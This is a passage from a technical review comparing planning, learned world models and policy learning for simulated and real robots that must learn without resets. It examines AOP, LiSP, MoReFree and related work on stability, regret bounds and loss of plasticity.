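AOP performed almost as well as POLO while using about 12% as many simulated planning steps per action as full MPC (roughly 3,100 instead of 25,600).

Planning's clear lead in the first comparison disappeared when the policy could observe the target speed. TD3's reward rose from −2.42 to 0.40, while plain MPC's barely changed, from −0.30 to −0.28, so TD3 beat a planner with a perfect model. Most of TD3's deficit in the first comparison came from having to relearn after each change it couldn't observe. Plain MPC never had this problem because its simulator was always up to date.

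Plain MPC had a different weakness, which a visible target speed didn't fix. It ignored all reward after its 80-step horizon, although at γ = 0.99 a steady reward still has 45% of its discounted value left at that point. Hopper can't get up after a fall, so a plan that gains speed for 80 steps but ends off balance can lose a lot of later reward. POLO did much better with the same simulator, which suggests that the missing terminal value was the main cause of plain MPC's worse result.

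The Hopper experiment therefore separates the problem of slow policy updates after unobserved changes from that of short-sighted planning without a terminal value. The results for the other walkers are harder to interpret. TD3 also did badly with the Ant and the Humanoid when nothing in the world changed, so the changes alone can't explain its low scores in the changing versions. Lu and colleagues point out that policy learners can fail early in a run in ways that are hard to recover from, which would hurt them in a fixed world too.

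### Short-term and long-term regret

Lu and colleagues analyse these failures by splitting regret into two parts. Suppose the best possible plan earns R\* over H steps and ends in state s\*, while the agent's plan earns R and ends in state s. Write V\* for the value of a state if the agent acts perfectly from then on. Then

total regret = (R\* − R) + γᴴ[V\*(s\*) − V\*(s)]

R\* − R is the short-term regret. The difference in square brackets is the long-term regret, which measures how much worse the agent's position is when the plan ends.

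In the running and walking example, with γ = 0.9 and a horizon of three steps, running earns 5.42 and walking earns 2.71. Running has a short-term regret of −2.71 because it earns more over the horizon than walking, the best plan. The robot then ends up on the ground in a state worth 0 instead of standing in a state worth 10, so its long-term regret is 10. The total regret is −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. Plain MPC reduces only the short-term regret, which increases the total in this example.

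Their Lemma 1 puts an upper limit on long-term regret. It adds together a term for greed, a term for the largest error of the terminal value function, ε_V, and a term for how far the search falls short of the best plan, ε_P. The greed term is

2Rmax/(γᴴ(1 − γ))

where Rmax is the largest reward, positive or negative, that one step can bring. Unfortunately, this term is too large to be useful. If every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, the values of two states can never differ by more than 2Rmax/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does. Dividing by γᴴ, which is less than 1, only makes the limit looser. As stated, then, the lemma rules out nothing.

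The version in the appendix is tighter, because a plan can be greedy only for as long as it lasts:

2Rmax(1 − γᴴ)/(γᴴ(1 − γ))

The greed term is below the trivial limit only when γᴴ is more than one half. At γ = 0.99, the horizon must be shorter than 69 steps. Lu and colleagues don't report their γ, but if it was 0.99, the greed term at AOP's longest horizon, 80 steps, would be 1.23 times the trivial limit.

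Even where the appendix version is informative, it can be far from the truth. Give the walking robot a perfect terminal value and a perfect search. It walks, and its long-term regret is 0, yet the greed term still allows 14.9. An earlier line in the proof is more useful:

total regret ≤ γᴴ(2ε_V + ε_P)

This limit falls to zero when the values and the search are perfect. It applies to total regret, which the agent should minimise. Some long-term regret is acceptable if the short-term gain outweighs it.

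The inequality also applies to plain MPC, which has no terminal value. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, note that leaving out the terminal value is the same as setting it to 0 everywhere, so its error is as large as the largest true value. At γ = 0.99, this error can be 100 times the largest reward.

The lemma covers ways a planner can go wrong but has no term for a policy's errors, so none of this proves that planning works better than using a policy.

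The perfect model also favours long plans. In Sikchi and colleagues' bound for learned models, a longer plan increases the model-error term but reduces the effect of value errors. The true simulator has no model error, so only the reduction applies. *Reset-Free Lifelong Learning with Skill-Space Planning* (2020), by the same lead author as AOP, later described terminal values as unstable and difficult to learn in a lifelong setting.

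### Why the policies were slow to recover

Lu and colleagues suspected that the policies got worse after changes because they explored too little. Later work supports part of this explanation. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), PPO controlled an Ant on ground whose friction kept changing. It did well at first, then deteriorated sharply over successive changes. Three modified versions of PPO declined much less, and the best stayed almost as good as at the start. So the training method seems to cause some of the decline, and better training can avoid it.

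Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity, meaning that a trained network gets worse at learning anything new. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) link it to the random noise that PPO adds to its actions to explore, which usually shrinks during training. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average size of the training gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ as the noise level σ approaches zero, which makes updates unstable. Their experiments also connect low noise with worse adaptation. These results fit the 2019 guess for PPO, but not necessarily for TD3, and they say there is still no consensus on the causes of loss of plasticity.

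A policy may not need further training if it can estimate what has changed. The locomotion network of Liu and colleagues did this from several seconds of past movement. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) used only 0.4 seconds. They trained one network to estimate a robot's joint limits and body weight from its recent movements, then passed the estimates to a second, fixed network that controlled the legs. A real quadruped using this method kept walking with a locked leg or a 5 kg load, while policies without adaptation failed.

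These changes are much like those applied to the simulated Ant and Humanoid. The 2019 comparison did not include a policy of this kind, which could well have narrowed the gap if it had been trained on similar changes. For Hopper, the policy would also need its recent rewards as input, because Hopper's movements don't reveal the hidden target speed.

An exact model doesn't guarantee that planning wins after a change either. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, trained policies on small episodic tasks, changed the dynamics, and compared each old policy with a tree search that used a correctly updated simulator. They also tested a mixture that rates each action by

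α × (old value estimate) + (1 − α) × (search estimate)

When gravity was raised from 9.8 to 50 m/s² in a pole-balancing task, the old policy scored 22 and search scored 779. The mixture scored 2,500, as high as the policy had scored before the change. But in a spacecraft-landing task with the strongest wind, the old policy scored 113 and search scored −119. Search had scored −77 even without wind, so it was presumably too limited for the task. The mixture worked best when set to ignore the search, so it did no better than the old policy.

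### How much search an agent needs

AOP's figure of 12% doesn't apply to other tasks. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller search budgets that kept success rates close to those of full planning. Using learned world models and episodic tasks, they ran the reduced and full planners from the same starting points, and accepted a smaller budget once the results made a large loss of success unlikely. The accepted budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full search, depending on the model and the task. In one pushing task, the planner succeeded 96% of the time whether it scored 2,400 or 9,000 action sequences per decision, although it often chose different actions under the two budgets.

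This method fixes one budget for a whole task, whereas AOP changes its budget from state to state. *AdaReP* (2026) instead saves computation by planning less often. Its controller follows the current plan until the observed state differs from the predicted one by more than a threshold. For a robot that can't be picked up, that threshold has to be low enough to trigger a new plan before a fall becomes unavoidable.

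Learning the terminal value also takes computation. POLO runs a new search for every state it trains on. Sikchi and colleagues avoid these searches by training the value function alongside an ordinary policy and searching only when the agent has to act.

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, train a small network to decide when to plan. At each decision, it selects either a fast policy or a short, medium or long plan from an exact model. The policy is an ensemble of networks, and their disagreement is one of the small network's inputs. Every action takes one unit of time, and planning k steps ahead takes another k/2. Over five tasks, the combination did better than always using the policy or always planning at any one length.

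In one of these tasks, an agent pushes boxes around a small grid, and a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good. The combined agent scored −24.3, compared with −44.7 for always making medium-length plans, the best fixed strategy, and −133 for always using the policy. When Labiosa and Hanna removed the disagreement signal, the combined agent's score dropped to −73.9. Much of its success therefore depended on detecting when the policy was unreliable.

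They then let the policy keep learning by imitating the plans. In all three tasks where they tried this, including the one with the boxes, the agent gradually stopped planning and used the policy alone. Each attempt started afresh, though, so getting a box stuck during training ended only that attempt.

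## Planning over learned skills with a learned model

The planners in the perfect-model experiment on simulated walkers had no prediction errors to deal with. *Reset-Free Lifelong Learning with Skill-Space Planning*, by Lu, Grover, Abbeel and Mordatch (2020), gives the planner a learned model instead. Its algorithm, Lifelong Skill Planning (LiSP), searches over learned patterns of movement, called skills, rather than individual motor commands. Lu and colleagues argue that an agent without resets has to use its model to choose safe actions, not only to train a policy.

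### A trained policy that falls when it keeps learning

Their first test used Hopper, the one-legged robot that can't stand up after a fall. Two algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), trained policies to convergence with ordinary resets. SAC trains a value function, the critic, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high critic values, with a bonus for randomness. MBPO trains a policy in much the same way, but on short rollouts from a learned model. Both act directly from the policy, without search.

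The researchers then took the resets away and let training continue. Every agent failed catastrophically during a run of about 6,000 steps. A comparison run with frozen weights, in which the policy acted but no longer changed, did not collapse. The reward depends on the robot's height z, its speed v and a target speed v\*:

reward = −5(z − 1.8)² − |v − v\*| + |v\*|

With a target speed of 1, a robot gets −0.25 per step if it moves at that speed at a height of 1.3, and −12.8 if it lies still at a height of 0.2.

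The converged policies were therefore good enough to keep Hopper upright, but further updates ruined them. Without resets, the first update that makes the policy worse can end the run, whereas with resets the agent would lose only one episode and the critic would learn from the fall. SAC updates its policy at every step, so if each update had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a fall, the robot would have about a 0.25% chance of lasting 6,000 steps.

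This is weaker than the claim that an agent without resets has to plan. A frozen policy also avoided the collapse without any search, though it can't adapt if the task or the robot changes. An agent could also act with a frozen copy of its policy while it trains another, and switch only after checking the new one in a model. Lu, Grover and colleagues didn't test this. MBPO's failure does support part of their argument, because MBPO fell even though it had a learned model.

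### How LiSP learns its skills

A skill in LiSP is a list of numbers z, each between −1 and 1, that the policy receives together with the state. Changing z changes how the same network moves the robot. The agent starts with a set of recorded transitions and repeats these steps, first on the recorded data and then throughout its life:

1. Train an ensemble of four dynamics models on all transitions so far. Each one predicts an average next state and a variance.
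2. Pick a recorded state at random, and draw a skill from the skill-practice distribution, a network that proposes skills worth practising in that state.
3. Let the skill policy choose an action, and let a randomly chosen member of the ensemble predict the next state. The rollout stops after this one step, because longer ones would compound the model's errors.
4. Score the predicted step with an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates for itself and which doesn't depend on the task.
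5. Use SAC to train both the skill policy and the skill-practice distribution to earn more of this reward.

The intrinsic reward comes from an earlier algorithm, Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills (DADS):

intrinsic reward = log [ q(s′ | s, z) / ((1/L) Σ q(s′ | s, zᵢ)) ]

Here q is another network that estimates how likely the next state s′ is when the robot uses skill z in state s. The sum runs over L = 16 randomly drawn skills. The reward is high when the skill has a predictable effect that other skills rarely have. If q gives 0.8 for the chosen skill and 0.1 on average for the random ones, the reward is log 8, or about 2.1. If every skill leads to the same state, the reward is 0. Averaged over many steps, this reward approximates the mutual information between the skill and the next state, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other.

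A disagreement penalty keeps the skills close to the data. LiSP measures the average squared distance between the predictions of the ensemble members. If this exceeds a threshold (0.05 for Hopper), a penalty of −30 replaces the intrinsic reward, so the policy learns to avoid actions whose results the models predict differently. The penalty comes from MOReL, an algorithm that trains a policy entirely on recorded data. The planner's score has no such term, and Lu, Grover and colleagues found that adding uncertainty to it worked poorly.

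The skill-practice distribution makes up for the one-step rollouts. A skill that lasts only one step from an arbitrary state is hard to associate with longer behaviour. When a version of DADS picked a new skill at every step while training the four-legged Ant, it learned much less varied skills than when each skill lasted 200 steps. In a small crafting game where the agent had to make tools in the right order, LiSP did far better with the skill-practice distribution than when it practised skills at random.

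### How LiSP plans

LiSP chooses actions by running MPPI over sequences of skills. Each plan covers 180 steps and consists of 60 skills, each held for three steps. The planner samples 400 sequences and refines them in ten rounds. It scores each sequence by its predicted task reward, averaged over the ensemble, then executes one action and plans again. With 20 simulated copies of each sequence, choosing one action takes 400 × 180 × 10 × 20 = 14.4 million model predictions. This is acceptable in a simulator that can be paused during planning, but it would be a serious problem on a real robot.

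LiSP does not need a terminal value function because its planning horizon is long. At γ = 0.99, only 16% of the discounted value of a constant reward lies beyond 180 steps. Leaving out this function also removes a learned component whose updates could bring back the instability seen in SAC.

LiSP keeps training its skill policy with SAC, so a bad update can still ruin a skill. But the planner simulates the current skill policy action by action, so if a skill has started to tip the robot over, the model can predict that and the planner can choose another skill. DADS instead uses q to predict the effect of a whole skill, and those predictions go out of date when the skill changes.

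### Why skills make long plans possible

The main comparison was PETS, which also runs MPC with an ensemble of models but searches over raw actions. To find out why PETS did worse, Lu, Grover and colleagues measured the Hopper model's one-step error on actions from the skill policy and on actions drawn uniformly at random. Most errors were about the same size in both sets, but the model was badly wrong on a few of the random actions.

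Even a few such errors matter, because a planner tends to pick the plans whose reward the model overestimates, and searching harder makes this worse. Suppose the model greatly overestimates the result of one random action in 1,000. A random plan of 180 actions then has about a 16% chance of containing at least one such action. Out of 400 such plans, roughly 66 would look better than they are, and MPPI would give them the most weight.

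Using skills limits the search to movements that the policy has practised and for which the models' predictions mostly agree. As with the hexapod's precomputed movements, the planner can't choose any other movement, even one that is the only way to prevent a fall.

Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *Skill-JEPA*, using world models trained on recorded behaviour. Planners for these models normally start from random Gaussian actions. For a four-legged robot, that means unrelated commands to eight joints, unlike the coordinated steps in the data. Skill-JEPA instead compresses each run of four actions into a short code, and a decoder turns the code back into actions suited to the current state. During training, a penalty pushes the codes towards the Gaussian distribution that the planner samples from.

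The paper gives a limit for the model's average error on the first plans the planner tries:

error on first plans ≤ error on training data + B√(D/2)

B is the largest error possible, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the codes seen in training differ from those the planner samples. If D is 0.02, the extra error is at most a tenth of B. If D is 2 or more, the extra term is at least B, so the limit is uninformative because the error can't exceed B anyway. The result covers only one prediction step and the first round of search.

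Across four tasks and three world models, planning over skills raised success from 42% to 62% on goals 80 steps away, and from 0.4% to 38% on goals two cells away in a maze with the four-legged robot. The data, the planner and the length of the action sequences were the same with and without skills. The gains disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty but kept the extra networks. The model with skills was no more accurate than the others on recorded data, but it was more accurate on the plans that the planner tried, as Lu, Grover and colleagues had argued for Hopper.

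One exception was a task that involved pushing an object, where skills improved success even though the model's long predictions got no better. Skills must therefore help in some other way as well, and Couso Coddou and colleagues suggest that skills focus the search on useful behaviour. Another exception was a task with two rooms, where choosing the best of one round of random skills reached 94% of the goals 80 steps away, while refining the search over several rounds reached only 69%. Apparently, a planner that uses skills can still choose plans that rely on the model's mistakes.

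### Five steps of lookahead with an unstable critic

Another experiment in the LiSP paper is better evidence for planning itself, because it uses no skills. Lu, Grover and colleagues added a planner to the pretrained SAC agent for Hopper, which searched five steps ahead over raw actions and used SAC's critic for the terminal value. They then continued training without resets for 10,000 steps.

When only the dynamics model kept learning, the robot was very stable. When the critic and policy kept learning too, the planner became unstable but mostly avoided catastrophic failure. The ordinary SAC agent failed. So an agent that plans by search can avoid catastrophic failure during critic updates that would make an agent acting directly from its policy fail.

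It is less clear that looking ahead was the reason. Five steps of Hopper last only 0.04 seconds at the simulator's standard time step, which is too short to foresee most falls. Discounting over five steps barely reduces the critic's errors either, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.95. But the planner also replaced the policy network, so a bad update to that network could no longer directly change the agent's actions. The paper doesn't include a search over single actions with the same critic, which would have separated these two effects.

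The stable result with a fixed critic also suggests a simpler design than LiSP, combining a short search, a model that keeps learning and a fixed value function. This would suit a robot with one permanent task, but if the target speed changed, the value estimates would still be based on the old target.

### Staying upright for 5,000 steps

In the main test, Lu, Grover and colleagues changed the target speed every 1,000 steps. The targets were 0, 1, −1, 2 and −1 for Hopper and 1, −1 and 1 for Ant, with negative numbers meaning backward movement. They ran LiSP five times on each robot, and most of the runs stayed stable and adapted to each new target immediately. LiSP outperformed SAC, MOReL and planning over raw actions, which were each run three times.

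"Most" means that some runs did not stay stable. For a robot that can't get up, that is a high failure rate, because 5,000 steps of Hopper last only 40 seconds at the standard time step. LiSP has no safe set or hard constraints, and it doesn't guarantee that a safe plan will exist at the next step. The paper describes safety as more a matter of stability and control than of avoiding a specified cost.

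Each run also started with a million transitions that a SAC agent had collected while it learned the task with resets. That data presumably included many falls, so LiSP's model could learn about falls without the robot risking one. The 5,000 steps of the reset-free run added only 0.5% to the dataset. Only the target speed changed, while the robot's body and the ground stayed the same, so the dynamics the model had learned still applied. As in the perfect-model experiment, the planner also had the advantage of being given each new reward function immediately.

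The researchers also tested LiSP without any learning during the run. All the skills came from data on hopping forwards. This table shows the average performance on a scale where 1 is the best possible:

| Hopper task | LiSP, 1 million transitions | LiSP, 200,000 transitions | Action planning, 180 steps | Action planning, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, forwards | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
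| Slow, forwards | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Slow, backwards | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The two versions of action planning probably failed for different reasons. The 180-step version relied on long chains of predictions for unfamiliar actions. The 25-step version made fewer predictions, but 78% of the discounted value of a steady reward lay beyond its horizon, and it had no terminal value to account for it. The 180-step version was also erratic. It scored 0.49 on the slow forward task with a standard deviation of 0.42, so at least one run probably stayed upright.

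The scores reveal little about how well the robot followed its target speed, because of how the paper calculates performance:

performance = 1 − 0.8(z − 1.3)²/1.3² − 0.2|v − v\*|/4

Here z and v are averages over the run. With a target speed of 2, a Hopper that stood still at a height of 1.3 would score 0.9, higher than any score in the table, and one lying still at a height of 0.2 would score 0.33. The table is therefore good evidence that LiSP kept the robot upright and that action planning mostly didn't, but weak evidence that LiSP hopped backwards after seeing only forward hops.

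Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, still treat these runs as a rare example of an agent that learns online with no resets and no signal that the task has changed. They point out the initial dataset and the known reward as limitations, and note that nobody tested whether LiSP can keep revising and combining a growing set of skills, as a long-lived robot would need to.

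### The volcano world, where planning made no difference

Lu, Grover and colleagues also built a small two-dimensional world with pits that trap the agent. The pits and goals moved every 100 steps, which freed any stuck agent, and the researchers counted each rescue as a reset. An earlier workshop version of the paper compared only LiSP and SAC, and LiSP needed far fewer resets. That comparison can't separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of having a model, because SAC had neither.

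The final version compared more methods, and all the model-based ones easily avoided the traps. One of these, MOReL, uses its model to train a policy and then acts without planning. The result therefore supports learning a model but not planning each action. It also doesn't show that skills are needed, since planning over raw actions worked too.

MOReL failed on Hopper, so the task seems to matter. In the volcano world, the agent observes where the pit is and can move around it. Hopper has to correct its balance continually, so a small change to the policy can cause a fall within moments. That may be why policy updates did so much more damage on Hopper.

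### Keeping a policy stable while it learns

The drop after pretraining also occurs in robots that are reset. *SMAC* (2026) reports that online training quickly undid what policies and critics had learned from recorded data, even when there was enough data to learn an optimal policy. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) describes a drastic drop at the start of online training on simulated robots, followed by a recovery. The loss is temporary with resets, but a Hopper that fell and was not picked up would not reach the recovery.

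Two recent remedies focus on the critic. SMAC pretrains it so that its values rise in the direction in which the recorded actions become more likely, which makes the first online updates less likely to pull the policy away from its learned behavior. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) discards the old critic on the grounds that long training on old data has biased it. It first trains a new critic briefly on the recorded data, because an untrained one could wreck the policy.

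Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, also traced a failure of SAC to its critic. When they removed the resets that happen at fixed times but kept those that follow a fall, a simulated arm that had to reach a series of targets often stood still or got stuck at a joint limit. The critic seemed to rate some actions so much higher than others that the policy kept choosing them for long periods. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, solved the problem in simulation, as did making the policy more random whenever its average reward stopped improving.

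On a real robot arm, layer normalisation repeatedly led to emergency stops, while extra randomness worked in the only run that tested it. For a robot like Hopper, extra randomness could cause a fall. The Hopper runs succeeded without timed resets, but the simulator stood the robot back up whenever it fell.

The longest test of continued policy learning is by McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*. The resets in the title apply to the weights of the network and not to the robot. At regular intervals, the method moves the weights leading into each neuron part of the way back towards fresh random values:

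new weights = (1 − r) × old weights + r × random weights

The amount r depends on how useful the neuron is, measured by the size of its training gradient relative to its layer's average. Neurons at or below the average get the largest r. At 10% above average, r is about a third of that maximum, and at 20% above, it is about 8%. Earlier methods replaced the least useful neurons completely, and such sudden changes could destabilise the policy.

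McCutcheon and colleagues trained a simulated Ant with PPO for 400 million steps across 2,048 parallel copies, changing the friction of the ground every 20 million steps. They counted a collapse when the return dropped by at least 8,000 and stayed down for 4 million steps. With ordinary training, the policy learned well at first but then collapsed, and its final return was below zero. With partial weight resets, none of the 15 runs collapsed. When a drop of 4,000 was enough to count as a collapse, there were still none with partial weight resets, while ordinary training and all the methods that replaced whole neurons collapsed in more than 40% of runs.

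So a policy can keep learning through many changes without planning, and gradient updates don't inevitably cause the instability that Lu, Grover and colleagues saw in 2020. But this Ant trained in episodes. A dip in performance didn't count as a collapse if it recovered within 4 million steps, whereas a single dip could be fatal for a robot that is never reset.

Meinert and colleagues describe one method, PT-DQN, that has learned without planning in a single uninterrupted run. It adds a value estimate that changes slowly and stores what stays true to one that changes quickly and then fades. The agent collected objects in an endless grid world while their rewards changed without warning, and a wrong move cost some reward but did no lasting harm. The obvious next test is to repeat the 2020 Hopper experiment with one of these steadier ways of training. If Hopper stayed upright while its policy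 kept learning, the case for planning in that task would depend on how quickly the robot adapts to a new target, and no longer on whether it survives.

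## Learning a policy inside a world model instead of planning each action

An agent with a learned model can train a policy inside the model, as in MBPO, and then act directly from that policy instead of searching before every action. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MPC does its computation when the agent chooses an action, while this method does it during training. *World Models* (2026) calls this method background planning.

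The strongest reset-free example is MoReFree, an algorithm introduced in *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025). It combines training a policy inside a world model with the older idea of having the agent learn to return to the start by itself.

### A reset policy that can stop the agent

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies that take turns. The forward policy earns the task reward, and the reset policy earns reward for returning to states like the initial ones, such as standing upright, so that the forward policy can try again.

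The reset policy's value function also serves as a safety check that needs no model or search. Before the agent carries out an action from the forward policy, it uses this function to estimate how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. When the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the probability of getting back.

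In a small grid world with states the agent couldn't leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a simulated task where the robot could knock a puck out of reach, the method received as much reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets. With a running robot near a cliff, it received more reward than ordinary training with about a tenth of the manual resets.

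The check is cruder in these larger tasks. The agent receives a reset reward between 0 and 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99, so values can approach 100, and the usual threshold was 10. Suppose the robot earns nothing until it is back and 1 per step from then on. An action that is certain to bring it back after 229 steps is worth about 10, and so is an action with a 10% chance of bringing it back immediately and a 90% chance of trapping it permanently. The check can't distinguish them, although only the first is acceptable for a robot that nobody can rescue.

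The method makes failures rarer, but Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has to visit a dangerous state, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it. An ensemble of value functions helped, and a single network failed to learn the puck task.

### How MoReFree learns

MoReFree's world model is a recurrent network from the Dreamer family of algorithms. Training it requires only recorded sequences of states and actions, so the agent doesn't have to return to the start between sequences.

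The agent has a goal-conditioned policy, which receives a target state along with the current one, and an exploration policy. Both practise only inside the model. The agent repeats this cycle:

1. Choose a goal.
2. Follow the goal-conditioned policy for half the cycle and the exploration policy for the other half.
3. Add the new data to the record and update the world model.
4. Run both policies in the model, and adjust each one to earn more of its own reward.

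Because the environment supplies no reward, MoReFree trains a network to predict how many actions separate two states, using pairs of states from imagined rollouts. The goal-conditioned policy receives a higher reward when the predicted distance to its goal is smaller. The exploration policy receives a higher reward in states where the predictions of an ensemble of small models differ more, since new data from those states should improve the world model most.

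With 20% probability, the agent heads for an evaluation goal (one of the states it will have to reach in the final test) and then for an initial state, in effect resetting itself. Otherwise it heads for a goal chosen for exploration. A trip out and back takes two cycles, so these trips fill a third of all cycles. Half of each cycle is exploration, so the agent spends about a sixth of its run heading for evaluation goals or initial states. During training in the model, 10% of the policy's goals are evaluation goals, 10% are initial states, and the rest are random states from the record.

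MoReFree plans only when choosing exploration goals. It takes this step from PEG, which Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Planning Goals for Exploration*. PEG uses MPPI to search over goals instead of actions. For each candidate goal, it simulates the current goal-conditioned policy in the world model and estimates how useful the final state would be as a starting point for exploration. Because PEG scores the state the policy would reach rather than the goal itself, it may choose an impossible goal if pursuing that goal would take the agent somewhere informative.

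In MoReFree's task with the four-legged Ant, a cycle lasts 500 steps, so this search runs at most once every 500 actions, and the policies choose every action without it. The search also doesn't check for safety, since it sends the agent towards places that the model predicts poorly.

### Less supervision and better results

Yang and colleagues tested MoReFree on eight simulated tasks. A point moves through a U-shaped maze, a gripper carries a mug to marked places on a table, a robot arm closes a door, and the Ant walks to a corner of a square room. The other four are standard and hard versions of two tasks in which a robot arm pushes a block or picks one up.

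The comparison methods mostly had more help:

| Method | How it practises | World model | Demonstrations | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoReFree | Evaluation goals, initial states and exploration goals | Yes | No | No |
| Reset-free PEG | Exploration goals only | Yes | No | No |
| R3L | One policy seeks the goal, another moves to unfamiliar states | No | No | No |
| IBC | Forward and reset policies with a curriculum of goals | No | No | Yes |
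| MEDAL | One policy seeks the goal, another returns to demonstrated states | No | Yes | Yes |
| Episodic SAC | Ordinary training with a reset after each episode | No | No | Yes |

MoReFree and reset-free PEG beat all the other methods in seven of the eight tasks, both in final performance and in how little data they needed. In four tasks, only methods with a world model learned anything useful. MoReFree matched or beat reset-free PEG in every task, and led it by 45% in hard pushing, 36% with the Ant and 13% in hard picking, the three hardest tasks. Yang and colleagues plot the absolute success rates but don't specify whether these gains are relative. IBC still failed at hard pushing after 2 million steps, three times its original budget.

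The runs were only approximately reset-free. Each run of the maze and mug tasks had one reset, at the start, but the door task had two, the Ant task four, and the hard block tasks five.

MoReFree also practises on the evaluation goals, which the table does not show, while reset-free PEG explores without them. Some of MoReFree's lead over PEG therefore comes from having the goals in advance. In the hard tasks, MoReFree recorded between 1.3 and 5 times as much data near the initial states and goals.

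The agent has to use that knowledge both when it acts and when it practises in the model. Performance on the hard tasks dropped when Yang and colleagues removed either use. If the policy never practises reaching the initial states, it can't get back to them reliably. If the agent never visits those states, the model has too little data about them. An agent that used only evaluation goals and initial states did worse than one that used the 20% mixture, because it explored too little.

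MoReFree didn't learn a policy that passed the test in the door task. Even with ordinary episodes and the true reward, the underlying Dreamer algorithms couldn't solve the task reliably after a million steps. SAC, which has no model, solved it in 200,000 steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that the door's movement is harder to predict than the right actions are to learn. A planner using the same model would have the same problem.

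### Corners that the robot can get out of

These results are good evidence that a reset-free agent should learn a model, but weaker evidence that it shouldn't plan each action, because none of the comparison methods did so. An MPC planner with the same world model might have done better or worse.

The tasks also avoid mistakes that can't be undone, which is where foresight matters most. Blocks did get stuck in corners and against walls, which Yang and colleagues call sink states. But the robot could get them out, and the researchers had given it a working gripper partly for that purpose. The same walls kept the block from falling off the table. There were no safety constraints, so pushing a block into a corner only wasted time.

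That time didn't count against the agent either, because Yang and colleagues used the deployment setting, which scores only the test episodes. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, the choice of setting could reverse the ranking of methods. On a door-closing task, they compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that alternates between a forward and a reset policy. The alternating method closed the door in every test episode, and ordinary learning never did. But ordinary learning earned slightly more reward per step over the whole training run (0.37 against 0.33, a difference within the margin of error). An agent can keep collecting reward by leaving the door closed, but it gives up reward when it reopens the door to practise.

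Learned resets have worked poorly where objects can be lost for good. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained large pretrained robot policies on simulated pick-and-place tasks, starting each task from the scene the last one had left. Objects gradually spread out and ended up beyond the robot's reach or on the floor. With a reset every 2,560 steps, one policy succeeded 14% of the time. Learning to put objects back, an approach taken from *Leave no Trace*, did no better, and a variant modelled on R3L failed at every task. The reset skills were as hard to learn as the tasks, and the robot could still lose an object while learning them. Resetting the scene whenever an object was out of reach raised success to 64%, but this required outside help and exact object positions from the simulator.

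Other recent systems try to automate that help. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a software agent restores the scene after each attempt by calling a series of ready-made robot skills. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) gives vision-language models control of the whole practice loop. Neither approach can retrieve an object the robot physically cannot reach.

### A real robot that is allowed to fall

The best evidence from hardware is older and comes from *DayDreamer*, in which Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) put a real four-legged robot on its back and let it learn from scratch with a Dreamer world model. It rolled onto its feet within 5 minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes later, and was walking after an hour. When the researchers then began knocking it over with a pole, it learned within 10 minutes to withstand light pushes or roll back onto its feet. When trained with SAC, the robot learned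 only to roll over, and people had to free its legs after they locked.

The policy trained in imagined rollouts of 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds at the robot's 20 decisions a second, and a value function estimated the reward after that. On the robot, the policy chose actions without search while training continued in parallel.

This is a single run, and people moved the robot whenever it reached the edge of the training area, though they didn't change its posture. The robot also fell repeatedly, which was acceptable because it could get up again and learning to do so was part of the task. Hopper can't get up after a fall, and its policies collapsed when they kept learning without resets. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) still presents *DayDreamer* as the demonstration that learning directly on a physical robot is feasible.

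A robot can practice inside a world model without moving. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), a newer Dreamer agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and then improves its policy purely inside the model.

Adding search may not help much when the model is poor. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when it received only the first observation and then relied on its own predictions, and in only 30% when it replanned from a fresh observation at every step. *Dream-MPC* (2026), however, argues that a policy frozen after training generalises poorly to new situations. Its planner starts from the policy's suggestions, improves them using the model's gradients and penalises uncertainty, and it outperformed the best existing methods. So a trained policy and search can work together,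 as they did in AOP.

### A safety constraint without restarts

MoReFree and *DayDreamer* have no safety constraint. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) adds one to a policy that learns in a single run, without a model or planning.

They would like the agent to stay in a set of safe states at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Without a model, there is no straightforward way to optimise a policy for that probability. They replace it with a constraint on discounted time spent in safe states:

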